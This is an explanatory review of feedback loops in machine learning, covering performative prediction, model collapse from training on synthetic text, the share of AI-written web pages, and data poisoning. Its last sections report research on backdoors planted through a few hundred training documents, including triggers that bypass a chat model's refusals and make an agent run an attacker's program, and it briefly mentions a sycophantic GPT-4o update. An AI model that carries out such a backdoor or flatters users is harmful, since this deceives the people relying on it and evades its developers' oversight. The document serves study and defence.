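The optimal model predicts default rates of 75% and 25%. The actual rates then become 67.5% and 32.5%, so each prediction is off by 7.5 points. But rates further from 50% make individual outcomes easier to predict, and the average squared loss falls from 0.2296 under the stable model to 0.2250. The model is optimal only for the bank's prediction loss. It causes more defaults in the riskier group than the stable model does, and part of its gain in accuracy comes from those extra defaults.

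Retraining settles in this example because people respond only weakly to the predictions. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it always converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit. γ measures how strongly the loss curves upward around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or parameters change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the process converges if that number is below 1.

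If people respond too strongly to a model's predictions, retraining may never settle. Suppose drivers avoid a road when a navigation app predicts a traffic jam there and crowd onto it when the app predicts it will be clear. Each prediction then turns out wrong, so a model retrained on the latest day alternates between the two forever. Even when retraining settles, the resulting model may be poor. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the population responds weakly, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case with a stronger response in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss on the data distribution it produces. According to the review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), researchers have extended the convergence results to neural networks.

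These results assume that developers observe the outcome for everyone. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows what can go wrong if they observe it only for people the model accepts. In loan terms, suppose 90% of applicants rent their homes, 10% own them, and all would repay. The bank's model has one parameter, which cannot be negative. Raising the parameter increases owners' predicted chance of repayment and lowers renters' by the same amount. The bank lends to anyone whose predicted chance is at least 50%.

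With repayment records for all applicants, the best value of the parameter is zero, at which everyone has a predicted 50% chance of repaying and gets a loan. But if the bank starts with any higher value, it lends only to owners. They all repay, so retraining raises the parameter to its maximum, and the bank keeps rejecting renters who would have repaid. This happens even though nobody changes their behaviour in response to the model. Valdrighi and colleagues keep rejected applicants in the training data and assume nearly the worst about their outcomes within a plausible range. In a lending simulation, this performed almost as well as training with every outcome.

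### When a model labels part of its next dataset

Suppose a photo website uses a model to suggest tags for pictures. Some users accept the model's tags, others write their own, and developers later train a new version on both. Taori and Hashimoto (2023) studied this kind of loop in *Data Feedback Loops*. In each round, they added some examples with human labels and some with labels from the current model, then retrained on the whole collection. The table shows results when the model supplied 80% of the new labels.

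| Task and measure | Level in the human data | Change during feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying small images: share the model labels "dog" | 50% | Rose by 0.8 percentage points |
| Describing scenes: share of people labelled female, in activities where the data already lean female | 70% | 90% → 97% |
| Completing sentences with beam search: quotation marks per text | 0.1 | 2.5 → 5.7 |
| Completing sentences with nucleus sampling: quotation marks per text | 0.1 | 0.4 → 0.6 |
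| Completing sentences with beam search: share of toxic texts | 23% | 14.5% → 11.5% |
| Completing sentences with nucleus sampling: share of toxic texts | 23% | Stayed at 14.5% |

Beam search looks for the most probable whole text, while nucleus sampling draws each next word at random from the most likely candidates. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks because repetitive texts in this task tended to contain many of them. The scene model's male bias grew too in activities where the data leaned male, so the gap between the two groups of activities widened.

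The dog classifier's bias grew, but its overall accuracy still rose by 1.6 points because the training set was ten times larger by the end. Developers who checked only accuracy would have concluded that every round of retraining helped.

Taori and Hashimoto explain the differences with pictures of health-care workers who could be either nurses or doctors, with nothing in the picture to show which. If two thirds of the pictures are labeled "nurse", a model that always gives the most probable answer will label every new picture "nurse". Adding as many new pictures as old ones then raises the share labeled "nurse" from 67% to 83%. A model that instead answers "nurse" at random two thirds of the time keeps the share at 67%, but it would be right only 56% of the time, compared with 67% for the model that always answers "nurse".

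They also prove a limit on how far a bias can grow. Let δ be the initial gap between the bias in a model's outputs and the bias in its training data, and suppose this gap does not widen as the dataset grows. If each round adds m human labels and k model labels, the bias never departs from that of the human data by more than

δ × (m + k)/m

The factor is 2 when people supply half of the new labels, 5 when they supply a fifth, and 20 when they supply a twentieth. For the scene descriptions, δ was about 20 points, because the first model labelled 90% of people female instead of 70%. Five times that gap is 100 points, so the limit would allow any share from 0 to 100%. Beam search does not meet the theorem's conditions, and the growth in quotation marks in its output exceeded the limit.

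The dog classifier also gives only its most probable answer, yet its bias barely grew. Taori and Hashimoto explain this with a conjecture that networks which fit their training examples almost perfectly reproduce the mix of labels within each group of similar inputs, much as random sampling would. To test this, they overtrained the language model, using five times as many training steps. With beam search, the final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8. But the texts became less coherent, and the rate at which the model repeated memorised training text rose from 11% to 25%.

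These experiments kept the inputs the same over time and assumed that every model label entered the next dataset. In practice, people choose which outputs to post. Their choices could remove errors or favour a particular kind of error.

There is less evidence from deployed systems. OpenAI's 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic shows how users' ratings of a deployed assistant can enter the training of its next version, but a single update cannot show whether the sycophancy would have kept growing. Baumann proposes ways for listeners to coordinate their behaviour so that a music recommender gives emerging artists more exposure. They rely on listeners' behaviour affecting later recommendations, but the change starts with the listeners rather than the recommender.

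### Obtaining the outcomes that decisions hide

#### Random exploration

A bank can lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom its model would reject. Because they are chosen at random, their repayments give an unbiased estimate of how often all the rejected applicants would default. Suppose a bank rejects 1,000 people a month and lends to 50 of them at random. If 30% of those borrowers default, with each default costing $5,000 and each repaid loan earning $500, the bank loses $57,500 a month. Its estimate of the default rate has a typical error of 6.5 percentage points after a month and 1.9 after a year. The bank loses the most money when the model was right to reject people, and borrowers who cannot repay are harmed too. Random selection may be unacceptable in other fields, since a court could hardly justify releasing or detaining defendants by lottery.

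Police could also send some patrols at random. Ensign and colleagues note that choosing between the districts at random every day would reveal their true crime rates. In the example that began with 51 and 50 records, suppose the police choose at random on one day in five and otherwise go to the district with more records. Over 100 days they visit A about 90 times and B about 10 times, so the records become 141 and 60. Those totals are still misleading, but dividing the new records by the chance of a visit gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 10/0.1 = 100 for B. To make this correction, police need to log how likely each visit was as well as the visit itself. If B had far less crime than A, many of the random patrols there would find nothing.

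Differences between decision-makers can help make up for missing outcomes. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, point out that a case with no recorded outcome because of one official's decision might have had one if a colleague had decided it. If cases reach officials more or less at random, a lenient official's records contain information about people a stricter one would reject. This does not help with cases that every official rejects. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that where experts consistently agree, developers can use their shared judgment to fill in missing labels. But if the experts share a prejudice, the new labels will contain it too.

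#### Measurement from outside the loop

Some outcomes exist but are missing from the developer's records. Mansouri gives the example of a hospital that does not know what happened to patients who later received care elsewhere, but could find out by linking its records with those of other providers. Developers can reduce the number of outcomes they need to look up by giving priority to cases where the outcome is uncertain and would make a large difference to the measured loss. Mansouri tested this method on loans whose repayments he knew but had hidden. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty that the missing outcomes caused, compared with 16% when the same number were chosen at random.

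For policing, the Oakland simulations used public health data to estimate drug use independently of arrests. Such sources have their own errors, as the vaccine surveys showed, and may cover fewer people or give less detail than the records they are used to check. They can still reveal a feedback loop if their errors do not depend on the model's decisions. A survey of drug use meets that condition only if people answer as honestly in heavily patrolled districts as they do elsewhere.

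## What happens when models train on text written by other models?

People publish much of what language models write, and developers collect some of it to train new models. Researchers call model-generated training examples synthetic data. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, people kept supplying some of each round's labels. In a harsher case, each model would learn only from the previous model's output. "Model collapse" is the usual name for the damage that builds up over such generations. A bell curve is enough to show how this damage arises.

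### The simplest case

A Gaussian, or normal distribution, is a bell curve defined by its mean and its variance, which measures spread. Suppose someone fits a Gaussian to n measurements from a population with variance σ². They then draw n new values from the fitted curve, discard the old ones, fit a second Gaussian to the new values, and repeat.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean, x̄:

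v = (1/n) × [(x₁ − x̄)² + … + (xₙ − x̄)²]

Squared distances from the true mean would average σ². But x̄ misses the true mean by chance, with an expected squared error of σ²/n, and the values lie closer to x̄ than to the true mean by exactly that amount. The expected value of v is therefore σ² − σ²/n, or (1 − 1/n)σ². Each later round shrinks the expected variance by the same factor, so after t rounds:

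expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^t × σ²

With n = 100, each round removes on average 1% of the remaining variance, so 100 rounds leave 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The effect is greatest for rare values. In the original population, about one value in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the variance fell to 37% of its original level and the mean stayed the same, values that far from the mean would occur about once in 1.4 million.

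The mean, however, drifts. Each round's sample mean differs from the mean of the curve it was drawn from, and these errors add up like the steps of a random walk. With n = 100, their combined variance after 100 rounds is 0.63σ², so the mean has typically moved by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation. This drift makes even the typical output wrong, in addition to the loss of variety caused by the shrinking variance.

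A common correction for the shrinking is to divide by n − 1 instead of n. The expected variance then stays at σ², but the error in the mean grows without limit, and the variance still vanishes in almost every chain. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and products of such factors usually shrink. For example, a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75%. With n = 100, half of all chains keep less than about 36% of their variance after 100 rounds, while a few chains with very large variances keep the average at 100%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) proves a similar result for a Gaussian whose mean is known. The chance that the estimated variance is below any given positive level approaches 1, even though the average squared error of the estimate grows to infinity.

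Larger samples reduce both effects. According to Xu and colleagues, if the estimates have no systematic error, the sample size must grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds to keep the total error bounded. If the sample size doubles every round and the variance is known, the expected squared error of the mean never exceeds twice that of the first estimate.

### The *Nature* paper of 2024

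Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, extended this reasoning to language models and brought it to wide attention. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model begins to lose the tails of the distribution, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variance. They name three sources of error:

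- Statistical approximation error comes from finite samples. It causes all the damage in the example above if the population really is Gaussian.
- Functional expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the true distribution. A single bell curve fitted to data with two separate peaks will produce values between the peaks, where there may be no real cases, however large the sample.
- Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may fail to find the best version of a model that could represent the data.

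A finite sample can also miss rare facts and words. Suppose a fact appears in one of 1,000 training sentences, and a model that has learned every frequency exactly writes 1,000 new ones. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a fact that appears in 1% of the training sentences, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. If each model learns only from its predecessor's output, a fact that disappears cannot return. Shumailov and colleagues show that such a chain of models must eventually produce a single item over and over.

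Their theorem for Gaussians also assumes that each generation trains only on the current model's output. The original article misprinted this condition, and Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) fixed it in *Author Correction*.

The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125M, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave the model each 64-token passage of the original text and had it write the next 64 tokens, which produced a synthetic dataset the same size as the original. They trained the next generation of the model on that dataset and repeated the procedure.

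Fine-tuning on real text lowered the first model's perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity falls as a model gives real text a higher probability, and a perplexity of 34 is equivalent to choosing among 34 equally likely tokens at every step. Later generations, trained on model-written text, did worse but still learned part of the task. The damage was minor when every generation also received a random 10% of the original text.

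Later models mostly wrote text to which the first model assigned high probability, but they also wrote passages that it would almost never have produced. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition did not help and roughly doubled the perplexity.

The model was small even for 2024, and the experiment fine-tuned a pretrained model instead of training each generation from scratch. It also generated text with beam search, which reduces variety beyond what is lost through finite sampling. The experiment showed that recursive training can damage a language model, but it could not show how badly generated text would damage a commercial model trained on a growing collection of web pages.

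### Eight meanings of "model collapse"

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term, sometimes several in the same paper. The table groups the definitions by what a researcher would measure.

| What a researcher measures | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|
| Average loss on real data | A catastrophic rise |
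| | Any rise compared with training on real data alone |
| | Growth without limit over successive rounds |
| Shape of the model's output | Variance that falls towards zero |
| | Major groups of real cases that vanish or merge |
| | Loss of the tail |
| | Output unlike anything in the real distribution |
| Benefit of more training data | A departure from the rate of improvement that real data give |

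The OPT-125M result counts as collapse under some of these definitions but not others. Schaeffer and colleagues note that in an earlier version of that paper, perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The loss did not grow without limit, and they see no collapse under the definitions based on lost tails or merged groups. The strange passages do meet the definition based on unrealistic output.

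The Gaussian theorem has a similar problem. It proves that the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this growth comes entirely from the wandering mean, not from the vanishing variance as it might seem. Preserving the tails would therefore not prevent this kind of collapse.

Researchers can also disagree about what the same graph shows. Alemohammad and colleagues ran an experiment with generated faces in which the error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. They called this collapse because the error had risen, while critics said the models had avoided collapse because the error had levelled off.

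Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the most alarming results depend on the unrealistic assumption that developers delete all earlier data after each round and train only on the latest model's output. In practice, training sets have grown. Meta trained the first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Schaeffer and colleagues still consider the loss of tails a real threat, and mainly dispute predictions that future models will become useless.

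### Replacing data or adding to them

If the first batch of real values stays in the dataset, a bell curve's mean wanders much less. Suppose each round adds n new values from the latest fitted curve and keeps everything collected before. In round k, the new batch makes up only 1/k of the data. Its chance error therefore moves the overall mean by only 1/k as much, and adds 1/k² as much to the expected squared error. After k rounds, if the variance stays fixed, the total is

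(σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) proves the same bound for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. It also discusses an intermediate case in which each round discards all earlier data and generates a new batch as large as the accumulated dataset would have been. The table compares the expected squared error with that of the first round.

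| Round | Old data replaced, same size | Old data replaced, growing size | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

The middle column grows slowly but without limit. A larger dataset therefore accounts for only part of the benefit of accumulation. The rest comes from keeping the earlier data, including the real values, which make up only a thousandth of the accumulated dataset by round 1,000.

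Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The loss rose when each round's output replaced the previous data, but stayed the same or fell when they added the output to the earlier data. Models trained on larger but purely synthetic datasets still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the experiment tested whether models could preserve that collection, not human writing.

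The loss under replacement rose faster when sampling favoured more probable words. This suggests that beam search made the OPT-125M result worse than ordinary random sampling would have.

Accumulation was less successful with a model that generated pictures of faces, where error still rose, although much more slowly than under replacement. The pictures kept major differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses and accessories. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that keeps growing, so they say that accumulation avoids it. Someone who defines collapse as the loss of rare features could reasonably say that the same pictures show mild collapse.

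### When a small share of synthetic data stops progress

Bounded error may still be too high if developers expect more data to keep improving their models. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied linear regression on a mixture of real examples and synthetic ones whose answers differ systematically from the true ones. When there are many more examples than inputs, the expected squared error is approximately

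σ² × d/n + p² × c²

Here σ² is the variance of the random noise in the answers, d is the number of inputs, n is the total number of examples and p is the synthetic share. The constant c² is the average squared difference between the synthetic source's answers and the true ones, apart from noise. The left-hand term shrinks as n grows, but the right-hand term does not depend on n. The table gives the error for d = 100 and σ² = c² = 1.

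| Total examples | No synthetic data | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 | 0.0200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0100 |

With 10,000 examples, a 1% share of synthetic data makes almost no difference. With 100 million, the error is still very small, but it is about 100 times what it would be with real data alone. The widely quoted claim that 1% synthetic data can cause collapse therefore means that improvement eventually stops, not that the model becomes useless. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites the figure as 0.1%. Under the formula, any fixed share above zero eventually stops improvement, so neither number is a threshold.

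These results don't contradict those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues. In their regression model, the synthetic answers are wrong only because earlier models learned from finite samples, so larger batches in every round would reduce the error towards zero. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a gap, c², that stays the same however large the dataset is. A fixed gap is plausible if the model that writes the text cannot represent some pattern in the real data or consistently leaves something out. Their definition of synthetic data covers any source that differs from the real one, so human labels with a consistent error would also produce such a gap.

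Giving synthetic examples less weight helps, but in this theory the best weight approaches zero as the dataset grows. A developer would therefore lose little by discarding the synthetic tenth of a very large dataset, but it is difficult to identify which examples are synthetic.

Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on a mix of original children's stories and imitations written by another GPT-2 model. Even moderate amounts of imitation slowed improvement. They expected the improvement to stop eventually, so this experiment is better evidence for a slowdown than for a complete halt.

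Their theory also predicts that poor synthetic data harms larger models more than smaller ones until parameters outnumber examples. Beyond that point, extra size can reduce the damage but doesn't remove it.

### When keeping the old data is enough

*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) extends the results on accumulation from the regression studies, whose models only label existing inputs, to a broad class of models that generate entire examples. Barzilai and Shamir assume that developers fit each model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that give the training data the highest probability. They also assume that the probabilities change smoothly with the parameters and that the data contain enough information to tell nearby parameters apart. Under these assumptions, the error stays close to that of a single round, even as the real share of the dataset approaches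 zero. The number of new examples per round has to grow only about as fast as a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds.

Without these conditions, accumulation can fail quickly. Barzilai and Shamir construct distributions for which the first model is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of being badly wrong, even though its training set still contains all the original data. They built these cases to test the limits of the theory and do not claim that the cases resemble language. They think neural networks satisfy the smoothness conditions at least approximately but do not prove it for any commercial model.

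Some kinds of damage occur before the final model is trained. Researchers with thousands of possible inputs often keep only those most strongly related to the answer. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies what happens when a model supplies those answers. Errors in its labels can push a relevant input below an irrelevant one in the ranking, and no later model can use an input that has been dropped. Accumulation prevents this only if the relevant inputs still rank higher in the combined data. If the order has reversed, a larger sample only makes researchers more confident in the wrong ranking. In a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 gene measurements, repeated labelling by a model moved the selected inputs away from those chosen using real labels.

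Average scores can hide damage in language models too. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports a test of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has about eight billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning the model on accumulated synthetic data strengthened skills it already had and weakened those it had barely learned. The generated faces lost their glasses in a similar way, but this model is much larger, and its losses have practical consequences for anyone who needs the weaker skills.

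*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) shows that a simple statistical model of language always collapses if it trains only on synthetic text. It also shows that when the training data includes real text, developers must limit the amount of synthetic text to keep the model close to the original distribution.

However, chains of learners do not always degrade. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* finds that successive generations of a simplified network can settle on a structured dataset. A more regular language may be easier to learn, but a model that makes its data more regular may lose the irregular facts in them. Developers also use synthetic data deliberately, often after checking it, and none of these results shows that this must fail.

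### Models that learn from one another

Web text includes output from many language models, so a new model may learn from its competitors' output as well as its predecessors'. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represent this as a network in which an arrow from one model to another means that the second trains on the first's output. The network also contains stable sources, which can be real data or models that no longer change. They define collapse as a model having a much larger error than it would have if trained on the same amount of real data.

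In this theory, a model can avoid collapse without seeing any real data itself if it learns from a second model that learns from a stable source, because each round renews the information. But a model with access to a stable source can still collapse. In one example, a model learns both from a stable source and from another model that trains only on its own output. The other model drifts further from the truth every round, and the first collapses with it. Under the theory, a model collapses if any model it learns from, directly or through other models, has no connection to a stable source.

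In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) tested groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small language models. They divided the WikiText-2 data equally within each group and fine-tuned every model on its share. In each later round, they pooled the models' output, shuffled it and divided it among them again. Every group had the same total amount of data, so each model in the group of 16 had only a sixteenth of it.

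The best group size depended on the number of rounds. A single model did best at first because it trained on all the data, but its perplexity then rose rapidly. Averaged over ten rounds, the group of four did best for both types of model in the main experiment. The group of 16 began with high perplexity but improved over time. Larger versions of the single model degraded more, which increased the advantage of using several models. Replacing a tenth of the synthetic text with original text reduced the damage, but the number of models had a larger effect.

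This is probably because models trained on different passages make different mistakes, and pooling their output partly cancels these out. Pooling may help commercial models less, because developers train them on overlapping collections of web text and their mistakes may be similar. Hodel and West also started every model from the same pretrained version and used original Wikipedia passages as prompts in every round. The experiment therefore shows that training models on separate data can slow degradation, but not that using many models is enough to prevent it.

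### How much generated text the web contains

All these results depend on how much synthetic text enters training sets. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of web pages that were AI-generated or AI-edited, meaning that they contained text a language model had written or revised. The sample was 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, in any language, with at least 500 characters of main text each. They used two automatic detectors and corrected for the detectors' errors with a statistical model.

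They estimate that about 24% of eligible pages contained such text in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year afterward. For 2019, when there was very little generated text, the method's estimates range from 0.8% to 4.9% across groups of websites. Some false alarms probably remain, but they are far too few to explain the rise.

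The share of pages containing AI-generated or AI-edited text differs greatly between parts of the web. Visokay and colleagues divided domains into six groups by PageRank, which scores a domain by how many others link to it and how important those are. In the highest-ranked group, which includes Wikimedia, the Internet Archive and the European Union's website, 11.6% of pages contained such text. In the lowest-ranked group, which includes small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, 27.5% did. The gap was nearly the same after they adjusted for language, page length and type of domain. The share was also higher in English than in other languages, and lower on government and university sites than on .com sites.

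The two least central groups contain about 70% of the pages and account for nearly 80% of the increase since December 2021. This could matter for facts that few people have written about. Thousands of pages discuss a famous company, but a dog-walking service in Louisville may have only its own site. If a model wrote that site and made a mistake, the crawl may contain no human account to outweigh it.

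These figures describe all the pages in a crawl, not only new ones. An old page stays in the count for as long as the crawler keeps finding it, so the overall share can rise even if the share among new pages is constant. Visokay and colleagues cite a study by the company Graphite, which found that the share among newly published English-language articles stayed roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. They also cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025, which found signs of AI use in about 9% of them. The three results concern different populations, so they can all be correct.

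### Why the share in a crawl is not the share in a training set

The 24% estimate counts pages, while language models train on tokens. If pages with AI text were on average half as long as the others, they would make up about 14% of the text. The estimate also includes pages that a person wrote and a model revised. These pages may contain new observations about the world, unlike the values drawn from a fitted bell curve.

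Developers often combine snapshots from many years, and the older ones contain less generated text. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report imply that roughly 2% of pages contained AI text in early 2023 and 11% did in January 2025. If a developer took an equal number of pages from each August snapshot from 2019 to 2026, about 8% of them would contain AI text, compared with 24% if the developer used only the latest snapshot.

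Filters then change the share of pages with AI text, in a direction that is hard to predict. Suppose a quality filter keeps 10% of the pages without AI text. If it keeps 15% of the pages with AI text, perhaps because they have tidy grammar and a clear structure, the AI share rises from 24% to 32%. If it keeps only 4% of them, the share falls to 11%. Publishers may also raise the share by blocking crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the thousand most visited websites block OpenAI's crawler more than twice as often as the top million do. If popular sites resemble the most central domains, this blocking removes pages with relatively little AI text.

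Training sets also include sources outside the open web, such as books and licensed archives, and some include synthetic text that the developers made themselves. Developers can check their own records to see how much synthetic text they added. They cannot count the generated text in scraped pages as easily, because pages are rarely labeled with who or what wrote them.

The evidence so far makes the worst version of model collapse unlikely for large language models. Archives still hold old human text, and most pages in the latest crawl contain no detected AI text, so developers do not have to train only on the previous model's output. But models could still improve more slowly or lose rare knowledge, and a developer who looked only at average loss could miss that knowledge disappearing.

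## How much can someone change a model by planting data?

Data poisoning is placing or altering training examples to change the model that learns from them. Most of the generated text in a web crawl is not poisoning, because it got there without anyone intending to change a model. A poisoner could be a criminal, a government or an artist who objects to the use of their work. They usually control only a tiny part of the data, and how much they can achieve with it depends on what they want the model to do.

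### Three aims

An attacker may want to make a model worse in general (an availability attack in the NIST taxonomy), make it give a particular wrong answer, or install a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

To degrade a model's overall performance, the planted examples have to outweigh the clean ones. Suppose they make up a share ε of the data. At the parameters that minimize the clean loss, that loss has zero slope, so only the planted examples push the parameters away. That push is proportional to ε, so the parameters move a distance roughly proportional to ε. Near its minimum, the clean loss rises with the square of that distance, so the damage is proportional to ε², and cutting the planted share to a tenth cuts the damage to a hundredth.

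Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove this for smooth losses in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, but they got a different result when they pretrained language models on partly corrupted text. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text was approximately C × ε^a, where a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training length. They suggest that rare examples contain much of what a model needs to learn, and that a model sensitive enough to learn from them is also sensitive to planted ones. In one version of their simplified regression model, dividing the planted share by 100 divides the damage by about 16 if the numbers of examples and inputs grow in proportion, and by about 460 if examples far outnumber inputs. In both cases the damage depends on the share, so an attacker who wants to degrade a model trained on twice as much text needs about twice as many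 planted documents.

A planted error is diluted only by other text on the same question. Suppose 10,000 documents compare two aircraft makers and are evenly split between them. Planting 250 documents that favour one maker raises its share of favourable documents from 50% to 51.2%. With a million evenly split documents instead of 10,000, the same 250 would raise it to only 50.01%.

Even less of the other training data conflicts with a backdoor. Attackers often choose a trigger that appears nowhere else in the corpus, so the model can learn what should follow it only from the planted documents, however large the corpus is. Training still has to include enough of them for the model to learn the connection.

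### The 250-document result

Earlier experiments measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. If an attack needed that percentage at every scale, poisoning a model trained on 260 billion tokens would take 260 million planted tokens, and larger models would be harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by keeping the number of planted documents fixed while the models and their datasets grew.

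The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a fixed amount of computation well, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through each dataset and trained a model on every combination three times.

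The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger in the prompt. A rise of 50 corresponds to noticeably damaged text. With 250 planted documents, the rise exceeded 200 for every model size by the end of training, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model.

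A larger model is trained on more clean text, which might dilute the planted documents, but it also learns more from each example, so the two effects could have cancelled out. The runs with half and twice the usual data help separate them by varying the amount of clean text while keeping the model's size fixed. The number of planted documents needed was still similar, so dilution seems to matter little for this backdoor.

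#### Why the number might matter

The researchers found a possible reason in a second set of experiments, in which they continued training Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5% and again found that success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen.

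The one exception was that the model needed more planted examples to learn the backdoor when the researchers packed many of them into the same batch. Training proceeds in batches, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters once after each batch, which is called a gradient step. Souly and colleagues therefore suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on planted data. Two hundred planted examples influence only 4 steps if they arrive 50 to a batch, but 200 steps if they arrive one to a batch.

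This hypothesis would explain why the size of the corpus matters so little. In a very large corpus, nearly all of 250 scattered documents will fall into different batches, so they influence about 250 steps whether there are thousands or millions of other batches. Souly and colleagues did not test the hypothesis separately and present it as a question for further research.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many planted ones the attack needed. They estimated from a fitted curve that an 80% success rate takes about 30 planted examples in the smaller dataset and 34 in the larger one. Other curves would fit the results about as well, so these numbers are rough. The size of each training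 step had a larger effect. In similar tests on GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of planted examples needed for 80% success ranged from 20 to 90, depending on the step size.

#### What further training removes

Further training on clean data weakens a backdoor, but often slowly. In one Pythia experiment, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 100 steps to 1,000 lowered it about as much as going from 10 to 100. Backdoors that at first worked almost every time could fade at different rates, depending on how the planted examples had been mixed into the data. In the Llama experiments, a backdoor learned at the start of fine-tuning had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples.

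Souly and colleagues also trained the Pythia model to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. This cut the German backdoor's success rate to almost zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%. But this training directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer would not normally know what that behaviour was.

The main experiment tested only a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, which is easy to measure but of limited use to an attacker. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The researchers also did not give the 72 models realistic post-training, the stages after pretraining that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The result therefore leaves open whether 250 documents would be enough to plant a harmful behaviour in a commercial chatbot, though it does show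 that the percentage of poisoned training data can be a poor measure of the risk.

### Backdoors after full post-training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an AI agent run a program from an attacker's website, through every stage of training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. Post-training used only clean data and had three stages: imitating good answers, learning from preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

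The backdoor survived when 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were planted. The researchers gave the 4-billion-parameter agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the harmful command. On average over three runs, one type of trigger succeeded on 92.7% of prompts and another on 10.5%. The rates per attempt were 50.9% and 1.8%. Models trained without planted text never produced the command, and the poisoned models were about as capable as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

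Larger models were more vulnerable. With the more effective trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew. But results varied widely between runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle size.

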